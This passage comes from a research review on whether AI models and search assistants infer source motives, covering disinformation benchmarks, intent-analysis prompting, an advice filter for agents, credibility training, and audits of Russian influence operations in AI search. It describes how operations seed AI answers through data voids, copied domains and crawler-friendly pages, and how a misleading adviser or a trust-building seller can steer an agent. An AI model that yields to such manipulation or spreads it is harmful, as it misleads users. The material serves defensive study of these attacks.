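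The small models lost most of their advantage when the researchers asked about one aim at a time. The last column of the next table, calculated from the dataset's totals, gives the score of a hypothetical program that recognises disinformation perfectly and assigns all five aims to every such article.

| Aim | Articles | Best small model | Best large model | Disinformation detector that ignores aims |
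|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Undermining international organisations | 234 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Promoting social antagonisms | 222 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The imaginary program has no information about aims, but it matches or slightly beats all 12 models on two of the five aims. Its weighted F1 is 0.57, the same as Llama's. It scores this well because annotators labelled aims only on disinformation, so recognising disinformation is enough to get much of the score. Real detectors are imperfect and would score lower. The anti-science scores are the best evidence that models can recognise a particular aim, since both kinds of model did far better than the program. But models might identify this aim from an article's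 topic alone.

RoBERTa Base's 0.82 is also hard to explain. Its scores on the five separate aims average about 0.59 when weighted by how common each aim is. Learning the labels together could help, because some aims often occur together, but going from 0.59 to 0.82 is a large increase on the same articles. Modzelewski and colleagues credit fine-tuning, but RoBERTa was fine-tuned in both tests. Until someone repeats the result, the lower scores are a safer guide to what these models can do.

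The small models also saw only the first 256 tokens of each article, or roughly the first fifth of an average one. In the flu article, that portion might not have included the mentions of the asylum seekers or the capsules. A model that sees so little may learn the style and subjects of unreliable websites instead of reasoning about purpose. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) deliberately uses style to detect an intent to mislead in texts about health and biology. That method could work well on careless authors, but a supplement company could evade detection by hiring someone who writes like a scientist.

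A better test would score aims only within the disinformation articles, where recognising disinformation would no longer help. It would also use websites that were absent from the models' training.

### Accurate articles and political assumptions

MALINT has no way to mark an accurate article as having a slanted purpose. Modzelewski and colleagues state that credible content is free of malicious intent "by its nature". Suppose a newspaper owned by a rival vaccine manufacturer correctly reports that the health ministry published its safety figures three months late. The annotators would label the article credible without considering why the newspaper ran it. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen and colleagues found that false claims moved opinions no more than selected true ones, so MALINT may leave out a large part of persuasion.

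The guidelines also count honest errors as disinformation, because annotators usually cannot tell whether an author meant to mislead. A journalist who misread the safety figures could therefore be labelled as having a malicious aim. A model trained on these labels would learn to assume that false documents are malicious and accurate ones are innocent, although neither assumption is reliable.

The five aims also reflect a political outlook. The definitions describe attacks on public institutions and science as threats to Western democracies, and attacks on alliances as often the work of outside powers. One label exactly fits an author who lies to discredit NATO, but none clearly fits an author who lies to make NATO look good, unless the article also takes sides in a party dispute. The European fact-checkers who designed the labels were describing the disinformation they usually see, which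 is reasonable for their work. An assistant that serves users worldwide would need labels that cover both directions, such as "raise or lower trust in an institution". Political skew is also a wider problem in models' judgements of sources.

### Whether a page supports a claim

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, avoid the link between falsehood and aim by asking annotators only whether a page supports a claim. The annotators did not have to decide whether the claim was true or guess who was behind the page. The dataset contains 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected using queries based on 20 claims common in Russian state media. Of these datasets, it is the closest to what a search assistant reads.

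Of the pages, 388 (18%) supported the claim. A list of known propaganda websites caught only 35% of these, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the claim. Most of the pages it missed were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia had backfired on Europe.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, had an F1 score of 0.71 on English translations and 0.73 on the original texts. If an assistant retrieved 1,000 such pages, about 178 would support the claim. Working from translations, GPT-5.4 would correctly flag 123 of these, miss the other 55, and wrongly flag 45 pages that don't support the claim. That is accurate enough for deciding which pages need a closer look, but not for discarding pages automatically.

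Smaller models raised more false alarms because they confused discussing a claim with endorsing it. Human annotators made the same mistake. When two annotators disagreed, a third decided in 62% of cases that the page did not support the claim. Tonneau and colleagues suggest asking the model to quote the passage that endorses the claim before it answers, although they did not test this.

Large models beat fine-tuned small ones in this study, the reverse of MALINT's main result. The small models scored only 0.47 to 0.51. They had few positive examples to learn from, and knowing that a page came from an unreliable website helped less here because many of the supporting pages came from respectable websites.

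A text's support for a claim is evidence of what its author wants readers to believe, but not of who paid for it. The *taz* commentator may sincerely think that sanctions are a mistake, so if an assistant inferred Russian sponsorship from the argument alone, its suspicion would be unfounded. Tonneau and colleagues warn that their labels are not judgements about an author's or publisher's views.

### Inferring the audience

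There is very little research on inferring a document's intended audience from its text. No established benchmark appears to exist for this task, and the closest studies address different problems.

- *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) has a model judge whether a summary suits a stated audience, such as high-school students or managers. The model does not have to work out the audience itself.
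- *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) deals with models that infer personal details from text, such as age, location and gender. These are details about the writer, not the reader.
- *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examines text that models write for particular demographic groups, which starts from a known audience and produces the text.

Labels for a text's aim sometimes hint at its audience. Stähelin and colleagues have a category called "Manufacture Consent and Identity" for tweets that build loyalty within a group, often with hashtags such as #IStandWithPutin. An author who uses such a hashtag is probably writing at least partly for people who already agree. But the researchers did not label audiences, so their results don't measure how well models infer them.

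Some documents contain plain clues about their audience. A medical review that uses "serum ferritin" without explaining it is probably for professionals, while a page that explains iron deficiency and ends with a discount code is probably for shoppers. A model could compare a document with several candidate audiences and choose the best fit. To test this, researchers would need documents whose authors had recorded the intended audience, such as advertisements with their original briefs.

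Style could mislead even a model that did well on such a test. An advertisement written like a medical review would seem to be meant for doctors, but its sponsor might want patients to find it and feel reassured by the technical language.

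## Making the model act on what it infers

Models often fail to use what they can infer about a source, as the gain from Wu and colleagues' added sentence suggested. Researchers have tried to fix this in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model analyses the author's aim, then gives a verdict on the text | An extra call to the model for every document |
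| Separate steps | The model judges a recommendation without seeing the argument for it, and a formula decides whether to follow it | Several calls per decision, and less benefit from good advice |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of when to believe a source | Thousands of examples, and access to the model's weights |

### Asking about the aim before the verdict

In the MALINT paper, Modzelewski and colleagues tested a prompting method called *intent-based inoculation*. The name comes from William McGuire's 1964 theory that people resist persuasion better if someone warns them that it is coming and gives them the means to argue against it. The method applies this idea to a language model in three steps.

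1. The model reads an article along with definitions of the five MALINT aims. It answers yes or no for each aim and gives a reason.
2. Software builds a new prompt from the article, the model's own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent.
3. The model decides whether the article is disinformation.

For the invented flu article, the analysis might include the sentence "The author accuses the health ministry of a cover-up to destroy trust in the ministry." The model would have that sentence in its context when it gave its verdict.

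The researchers tried this with five models from 2024 and early 2025, three ordinary prompts and five English datasets. The average F1 score rose from 0.716 to 0.778, a relative gain of 9% but only 6 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was larger on news articles (0.731 to 0.805) than on social media posts (0.686 to 0.720). In six other languages, the average rose by 14 points, with the largest gain in Estonian (0.72 to 0.89).

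The next table breaks these results down by dataset. The middle columns show the paper's scores averaged over all models and prompts. The last column gives the score of a program that labels every text as disinformation.

| Test | Ordinary prompts | With intent analysis | Flagging every text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALINT (news) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| EUDisinfo (pro-Kremlin articles and their rebuttals) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
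| CoAID (Covid-19 news and posts) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| ISOT (political news) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| ECTF (Covid-19 tweets) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| EUvsDisinfo (six languages) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The method lowered the score on the Covid-19 tweets in 10 of 15 combinations of model and prompt. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 0.80 to 0.73 with the simplest prompt. The researchers think that short posts give the model too little context to analyze intent. The method also lowered a few scores on articles. For example, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.78 to 0.74 on ISOT with the most elaborate of the three prompts.

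The ISOT and six-language results suggest that some of the gains may have come from the models simply becoming more suspicious. With ordinary prompts, the models scored below the flag-everything program on ISOT and barely above it in the other languages, so they were probably missing many cases. Anything that made them more suspicious, including a warning about hidden intent, could have raised their scores.

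Suppose that 50 of 100 articles are disinformation. One model flags 25 of them and no credible articles, for an F1 score of 0.67. Another flags 45 of them and 15 credible articles, for an F1 score of 0.82. The second model scores higher even though it wrongly flags 30% of the credible articles. Modzelewski and colleagues report F1 scores but not false alarms, so we can't tell from their results how much the method increases them.

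### Intent, or hints about disinformation

*PCoT* (Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought; Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same research group, has models look for persuasion techniques instead of aims. The model is given definitions of six strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem. It first explains which strategies a text uses, then judges whether the text is disinformation. Across five models and five datasets, the average F1 score rose from 0.711 to 0.815. Doing both steps in a single prompt gave only 0.765, so writing the analysis down first seems to help.

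The two methods shared two models and four of their five datasets, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4o mini gained about 8 points from the persuasion analysis and 7 from the intent analysis. Llama 3.3 70B gained 11 from the persuasion analysis and 4 from the intent analysis. Analyzing aims therefore helped no more than analyzing techniques, at least for these two models.

A further experiment in *PCoT* suggests that neither list matters much. The researchers replaced the six strategies with a general definition of persuasion that named no techniques, and the average score still reached 0.791, keeping about three quarters of the full gain. Most of the benefit apparently came from getting the model to think about persuasion at all.

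The intent analysis may also work partly by describing what disinformation looks like. MALINT's definition of undermining alliances includes the example of portraying NATO as an aggressor, and its definition of anti-scientific views includes the example of claiming that vaccines are meant to depopulate the world. After reading these examples, a model could recognise a matching article without considering its author. The largest English gain was on pro-Kremlin articles, which the examples fit closely. But the method also helped on ISOT, where many articles cover other subjects, so such examples cannot easily explain the whole effect.

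If inferring intent were responsible, models should do better on articles whose aims they identified correctly. Modzelewski and colleagues checked this for five models and five aims on the MALINT articles. F1 scores were higher for correctly read articles in 14 of the 25 comparisons, higher for misread articles in 10, and equal in one. This mixed result is hard to interpret because only disinformation articles are labelled with aims in MALINT. The correctly read and misread groups therefore probably contain different shares of disinformation, which alone changes the F1 score.

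A more direct test would give the model an analysis of the wrong aims, or the warning with no analysis. If scores rose just as much, the content of the analysis would not matter. Another version could describe common false stories without mentioning anyone's purpose.

Both methods also end with the question of whether a text is disinformation, which does not fit many commercial pages. The paid supplement ranking may contain no false statement, so "not disinformation" could be the right verdict, and the assistant would then repeat the recommendation. The persuasion analysis would not help much either. In *PCoT*, models found at least one persuasion strategy in 72% of credible texts, so finding one proves little. When they found none, their F1 score for detecting disinformation was only 0.39, and they could easily find none in a calmly written ranking.

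A search assistant could keep the written analysis, but the final question in its prompt could be how far each of a page's claims should change the answer, given who gains if readers believe it, rather than whether the page is disinformation. The assistant would then give the blog's praise very little weight but could still use its list of ingredients.

### Agents that follow bad advice

A prompt leaves the persuasive text in the model's context while the model makes up its mind. Sasha Robinson and colleagues tried removing it. In the October 2026 version of *Under the Influence*, they gave AI agents three kinds of task:

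- finding a safe download of a free video game demo among real websites, some of which carried viruses (4 tasks)
- choosing the best of several real listings for an item while avoiding a scam (10 tasks)
- choosing which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw (10 tasks)

The six models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Before each decision, the agent received a sentence or two of advice from another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer. The researchers told GPT-5 either to help or to mislead the agent, without telling the agent which.

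One task involved listings for a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. The helpful adviser recommended a car with documented recent work and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The misleading adviser praised the same convertible as rust-free and half the price of the others.

Without advice, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and misleading advice cut it to 30.6%. All six models did much worse with misleading advice. Success without advice had no significant correlation with success under misleading advice.

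The researchers then asked the models to rate the action that the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for misleading recommendations and +0.54 for helpful ones. The models could therefore usually tell good recommendations from bad ones when asked, but did not use that ability when choosing. Their judgement was weaker on the download tasks, where helpful recommendations averaged only +0.05. Robinson and colleagues think this is because nearly every page in those tasks looked dangerous.

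### A filter that hides the argument

The filter in *Under the Influence* divides each decision into three questions, which the model answers in separate contexts.

1. What action does the adviser recommend?
2. How good is that action, on the scale from −1 to 1? The model does not see the advice here.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

A formula combines the answers. It keeps a running estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1, and compares it with τ, the agent's own success rate on this kind of task. If the model rates the recommended action at *v*, the filter first converts the rating into a probability that a helpful adviser is behind it:

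ℓ = (1 + v) / 2

It combines this with the current estimate λ using Bayes' rule:

p = ℓλ / (ℓλ + (1 − ℓ)(1 − λ))

It then moves λ part of the way towards p. The step is larger when the rating is extreme, and a constant α limits it:

λ_new = λ + α · |v| · (p − λ)

Finally, the agent's own choice gets a score of τ and the adviser's choice gets a score of λ_new. If the choices differ, the agent takes the one with the higher score.

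Suppose λ starts at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time alone, so τ is 0.7. The adviser recommends something that the model rates at −0.5. Then ℓ and p are both 0.25, and λ falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5), or about 0.44. Because p is below τ, the agent keeps its own choice.

A recommendation rated +0.5 would instead raise λ to 0.56, still below 0.7. Three more would take λ to 0.62, 0.67 and 0.72, so the adviser has to make four fairly good recommendations before the agent prefers the adviser's choice to its own. A single excellent one can also be enough, because a rating of 1 moves λ from 0.5 to 0.75.

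With these starting values, one recommendation can move λ by at most 0.25 in either direction. An agent with τ above 0.75 will never follow a new adviser's first recommendation over its own choice, while an agent with τ below 0.25 will always follow it, however bad it looks. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2, the agents in the shopping and coding tasks succeeded every time with a helpful adviser and never with a misleading one.

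### What the filter gains and loses

The researchers compared the filter with a simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative". They set τ to each model's measured success rate without advice. The table gives average success rates; agents that received no advice averaged 71.2%.

| Protection | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
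| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Filter | 66.9% | 73.9% |

When the advice was bad, the filter raised scores by 36.4 points and the warning raised them by 18.1. When the advice was good, the filter lowered scores by 17.2 points and the warning lowered them by 15.6. On the coding tasks, the warning added less than one point against bad advice. The misleading adviser's objections there were technical, and a general reminder to be careful does not help a model answer them.

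The filter's success rate stays close to 71.2% whichever adviser the agent has. It protects the agent largely by making it behave as if it had no adviser. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many advisers are honest. If the share of helpful advisers is *q*, the table implies these success rates:

- ignoring all advice: 71.2%
- listening without protection: 30.6% + 60.5*q* points
- using the filter: 66.9% + 7.0*q* points

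The filter does better than ignoring or following every adviser only when *q* is between about 61% and 68%. If fewer advisers are helpful, the agent should ignore them all, and if more are, it should follow them all. This calculation counts every failure equally, though, and installing a virus is much worse than missing a bargain. An agent that handles money or passwords could reasonably reject a lot of good advice to avoid a small amount of bad advice.

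These figures come from 24 tasks. Each download task counts for 25 points of a model's score in that category, so the largest drop in the study, 75 points for Claude Opus 4.8, amounts to three tasks. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size, because on all three kinds of task both remedies helped when the advice was bad and hurt when it was good.

The filter also has weaknesses that the experiment did not test. For example, it follows a trusted adviser even when the model rates a particular recommendation slightly negative. In the worked example, λ reaches 0.72 after four good recommendations. If the fifth gets a rating of −0.1, λ barely changes and stays above 0.7, so the agent follows the bad advice. A seller could exploit this by publishing several sound recommendations before the one that earns it money. The rule could block such cases by also requiring a positive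 rating for the action itself.

The filter also does not account for motive as the rational model does. It has no term for what the adviser earns, and it treats every recommendation the model rates poorly as a sign of ill will. An honest adviser with information the model lacks would therefore lose influence, just as a dishonest one would.

That matters most for retrieved documents, because assistants search for things they do not already know. A model can tell without help that a $40,000 Camaro is suspiciously cheap, but it may not know whether one brand of iron capsule is purer than another. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning worked better than the filter.

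Hiding the argument is probably the part of the method that is useful for the paid supplement ranking. An assistant could extract the recommendation ("buy this brand") and ask, in a new context without the blog's text, whether independent evidence supports that brand over its rivals. If none does, the assistant has learned that the blog's praise is the only reason to prefer it.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

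Prompts and filters add time to every question, whereas fine-tuning could build the same behavior into the model. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained small models to use labels that rated each document's credibility as high, medium or low. They had found that existing models, including ChatGPT, responded only weakly to such labels in a prompt.

The researchers built about 15,000 training examples from existing question and dialogue datasets. A retrieval program labelled each document or sentence by how well it matched the question. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach the answer. The models learned to produce these explanations from the question and documents alone.

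One test used news quiz questions with four options. Up to three quarters of the documents were fake articles that language models had written to support a wrong option. The fake articles were labeled low and the real ones high. The table shows the share of correct answers when three quarters of the documents were fake.

| Model | No labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 41% |
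| LLaMA-2-7B | 18% | 21% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 33% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, credibility training | Not tested | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, credibility training | Not tested | 61% |

The row for ordinary fine-tuning shows that most of LLaMA's improvement came from training on the same questions and documents without labels or explanations. Learning about credibility added about 6 points on this test, but 14 on a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

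The best model answered only 61% of the questions correctly when the labels marked exactly which articles were fake. These models are old and small, and a current one would probably use clear labels better. None of these results compares a trained model with a strong 2026 model that simply reads the labels in its prompt.

The training labels recorded relevance to the question, not honesty, yet the models also used labels based on a document's age and source. They had apparently learned to prefer any document with a high label. This makes the method flexible, but the model depends entirely on whoever supplies the labels and infers nothing about the document's author.

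Pan and colleagues calculate their test labels with a rule that shows how much a single label can hide:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, both from 1 to 3. T is the document's age, and the brackets round down. A highly relevant clinical trial from a reliable journal would start at 3, but if it were two thresholds old, its credibility would fall to 1, giving it the same "low" label as a fake news article. A model can't use that label alone to distinguish an outdated document from an attempt to mislead.

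### Credibility from agreement

*CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility labels by comparing the retrieved documents with each other, assuming that credible documents tend to be more similar to the rest of the set. It then either gives these labels to the model from outside or, like CrAM, uses them to adjust the model's internal activity.

This method needs no information about authors, and it should catch a single false page among many accurate ones. But when many sellers publish sponsored content, it would penalize the accurate page instead. If five shops copy the same claim and one medical review contradicts it, the review gets the lowest score. The method would therefore reinforce the models' existing tendency to believe repeated text.

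The reranking method of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon has an optional step with a similar risk. That step passes some of a document's reliability to others with similar meaning, so a supplement advertisement that imitates a medical review could gain some of the review's credibility.

### Resisting false claims and accepting true ones

Training a model to resist persuasion can make it reject corrections from anyone. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces persuasion-balanced training, a method meant to avoid this.

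Two small models debated trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies, some of which tried to persuade and some of which accepted or resisted the other side. The result was a tree of possible conversations. Each reply received a score for its own answer plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it:

s(reply) = correct(reply) + Σ s(following replies)

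Suppose a model replies only "I disagree", and two correct answers follow in the conversation. The reply contains no correct answer, but it gets one point for each correct answer that follows, so it scores 2. If another reply accepts the other side's mistake and no correct answer follows, it scores 0. Training then makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely.

The researchers trained the model on equal numbers of examples where it should resist and where it should accept. They also trained versions on only one type of example. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B did on new debates.

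| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The model trained only to resist rejected nearly all valid corrections. In one example, it kept answering that Geoff Hurst was England's only scorer in the 1966 World Cup final, even after the other side cited the match report showing that Martin Peters had also scored.

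A test of resistance alone would have hidden this failure. Resist-only training cut the rate at which the 70B model adopted misinformation from 61% to 15%, while balanced training cut it only to 23%. A developer who looked only at this rate would have picked the resist-only model, which was far worse overall. Tests of training against biased sources also need to include honest documents that the model ought to believe.

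Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also investigated how a balanced model decides. They used a simple statistical model to predict when a trained Llama 3.1 8B would change its answer. The probabilities that Llama gave to its current answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict this correctly about 96% of the time. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference.

Balanced training therefore taught the model to compare how plausible the answers seem. This works for trivia, where a model can often identify the right answer even if it did not produce it. It fails when a false claim is plausible and the model has no information about the subject, as with a new supplement. The debaters also had no commercial interests, so the examples could not have taught a model to discount a seller's claims.

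### Learning which sources to trust from experience

People often learn which sources to trust without anyone labelling them, as when readers lose confidence in a newspaper that keeps getting things wrong. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that something similar happens to language models in training.

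*Meta-learning* means learning how to learn. Suppose statements from one website usually agree with the rest of a model's training data, while those from another usually conflict with it. A model that picked up this pattern could learn more from new pages on the first site than from new pages on the second, even though no developer told it to.

A track record of this kind reflects accuracy and not motive, and sites that appeared after training would have none.

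Reinforcement learning could teach a cruder version of the same habit. A fact-checking agent rewarded for each correct verdict may learn to accept claims from certain sites without reading the evidence, because doing so usually produces the correct verdict. Such an agent would fail to recognize an advertisement on a respected news site. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) treats such habits as shortcuts that developers need to reduce.

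### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

Developers who want to train a model to reason about motives could show it thousands of sponsored pages, each with the right response. Or they could teach it why a sponsor's interest matters and hope it applies the idea to pages unlike any in the training data.

Research on a different problem supports teaching models reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training differed considerably from the test. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped.

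Judging sources may work differently from behaving well in a dilemma, which depends on what the model chooses to do. To discount a paid review, the model also needs facts about who paid. Pan and colleagues trained on written explanations, but their comparison model lacked both the explanations and the labels, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations helped.

The choice matters because sponsors can remove surface signs, such as exclamation marks, that a model might learn from cases. A model that had learned to check who benefits from a claim would have a better chance of recognizing a sponsored page without those signs.

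### Training on author intent

Researchers have trained models directly on authors' intentions, but mainly to classify texts, as Modzelewski and colleagues did with their small models. The MALINT paper also describes a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues that detected misinformation better when it used features of the author's intent, although the intent labels came from a model rather than human annotators.

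A classifier of this kind produces a label, and an assistant would still have to use that label in its answer. Pan and colleagues trained models to use labels, but those labels described credibility rather than an author's aim. None of these studies trains an assistant to infer that aim and adjust its answer to it.

Developers could use the rational model to build the training data. They could write pairs of pages that are identical except for the author's incentive, such as a product review with and without a commission. They could then use the equations to calculate the target for each page, as in the worked example about commissions.

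Some pairs should teach the model not to react to a payment. If a company links to a trial the assistant can read, the commission should barely change how much the assistant believes the trial's results. In other pairs, the reviewer and the reader could share an incentive, so a larger payment should raise trust. Without these pairs, a model could get most of its training examples right by distrusting every page that mentions money.

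## Influence operations in AI search

State propaganda is a practical way to test whether assistants consider a source's motives, because researchers often know the sponsor. Outsiders can't easily tell which blogs a supplement company has paid, but public databases list the outlets that governments own or control. Researchers can ask an assistant about a claim that serves one of those governments, look up who published the sources it cites, and check whether the answer mentions any government ties.

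Several organisations studied influence operations in AI search in 2026. Some of their results are alarming and others reassuring, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

### How an operation reaches an answer

An influence operation can start by making its pages easy for software to collect. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. According to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), 98% of the operation's audited pages let AI companies' crawlers extract text without limit. This alone is weak evidence of design, since websites are open to crawlers unless they set restrictions. The writing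 is better evidence, because the pages used many statistics, rarely hedged, and attributed their claims to invented chains of sources, all of which Miller thinks models mistake for authority.

A page is also more likely to be useful to an assistant if it has few competitors. A *data void* is a topic that few reliable sources have written about, so a search returns mostly pages by people with a stake in it. An operation can find such a topic or create one, for example by inventing the capture of a village, which no reliable outlet will have covered.

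Copying makes one source look like many. The models that Miller and colleagues tested cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links. The best-known copying operation is the Moscow-based Pravda network, which has about 182 web domains aimed at 74 countries, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) points out that the network became noticeable after the EU sanctioned the state outlets RT and Sputnik. Copying may therefore also help blocked material reach European readers. Other sites imitate real newspapers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

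The language of the question also affects which pages the search returns. A question in Russian tends to bring up pages in Russian, many of which come from the Russian state or outlets that support it.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33% of their answers. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, both concluded that the network wrote mainly for AI systems rather than people. The American Sunlight Project called this tactic *LLM grooming*.

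Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They then asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

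All 34 citations came from the ten questions about narrow claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none, compared with about eight if citations had been spread evenly across all the questions. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly cite the network when they can find little else.

This is reasonable evidence, but the sample is small. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and many came from the same few questions. The researchers present data voids as an alternative to grooming, but an operation can do both by deliberately publishing on topics nobody else covers. They acknowledge that someone may have created some of the voids on purpose.

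Leaked Russian documents suggest that seeding is deliberate. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes the campaigns' goal as an "alternative information ecosystem" that would shape what AI systems later "know" about the war in Ukraine. The documents are evidence of intent but a poor guide to how well the campaigns work. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

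### Did Russia take Volnoye?

More recently, the non-profit Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers wrote questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

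| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented the claim as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted the claim | 60% | 20% |
| Presented the claim as true, as a share of all answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The two models' results look almost identical in the first row, which includes answers that repeated a claim in order to dispute it. The models differ much more in what they did after repeating a claim.

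One question the researchers asked Mistral was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. They asked it eight times and got four kinds of answer. According to the Global Disinformation Index, Russia had not taken control, but in July the Russian Ministry of Defence had announced that its troops had "liberated" the village, and state media repeated the announcement.

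| Kind of answer | What Mistral answered, in brief |
|---|---|
| Clean | There is no evidence that Russia has taken Volnoye, and the Institute for the Study of War does not list it among recent captures |
| Flagged | Russia claims to have taken it, but such claims are sometimes exaggerated, so check independent monitors |
| No judgement | According to the ministry, Russian forces have taken it |
| Presented as true | Russia has taken it, the ministry announced this, and no recent information suggests that Ukraine has retaken it |

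The fourth answer, from Mistral, shows that naming a source is not enough. It named the ministry but treated the ministry's announcement as proof. It also noted the absence of reports that Ukraine had retaken the village, which would matter only if Russia had taken it in the first place. It should have noted instead that no independent source had confirmed the capture.

Claude attributed the claim to the ministry, which had a stake in it. It told the user that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's answer varied when the question was repeated, but a user would have had to ask several times to discover this.

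### The language of the question

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined AI answers about Latvia's parliamentary election in October, a subject that reliable outlets cover well. Working for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, the researchers asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English. The questions covered voting procedures, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. Over ten weeks, the researchers collected 18,263 answers, or about 28 for each combination of question, language and assistant.

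The next table shows how often the answers cited sources that the researchers classed as belonging to hostile states. The figures for state-owned sources come from *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), in which Propastop, an Estonian site that monitors propaganda, describes the study.

| Language of the question | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Cited a source owned by a hostile state |
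|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Russian-language answers cited these sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. A companion study of Sweden's election found them in 20.9% of Russian-language answers and 0.1% of Swedish ones. The figures for Arabic and Somali were below 1%, so asking in a minority language does not by itself explain the high Russian figure.

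Most of the hostile-state citations came from openly Russian institutions and media, although the most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Covert seeding does not explain these citations, because the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them and they did not increase before the election. Data voids do not explain them either, because the sources appeared most often on well-documented topics.

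The assistants' search systems greatly affected how often they cited these sources. Gemini cited them in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's service in 16.8%. All four had the same web to search, so developers evidently have some control over the result. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped using Sputnik Latvia and the news agency RIA Novosti, possibly because its filters changed.

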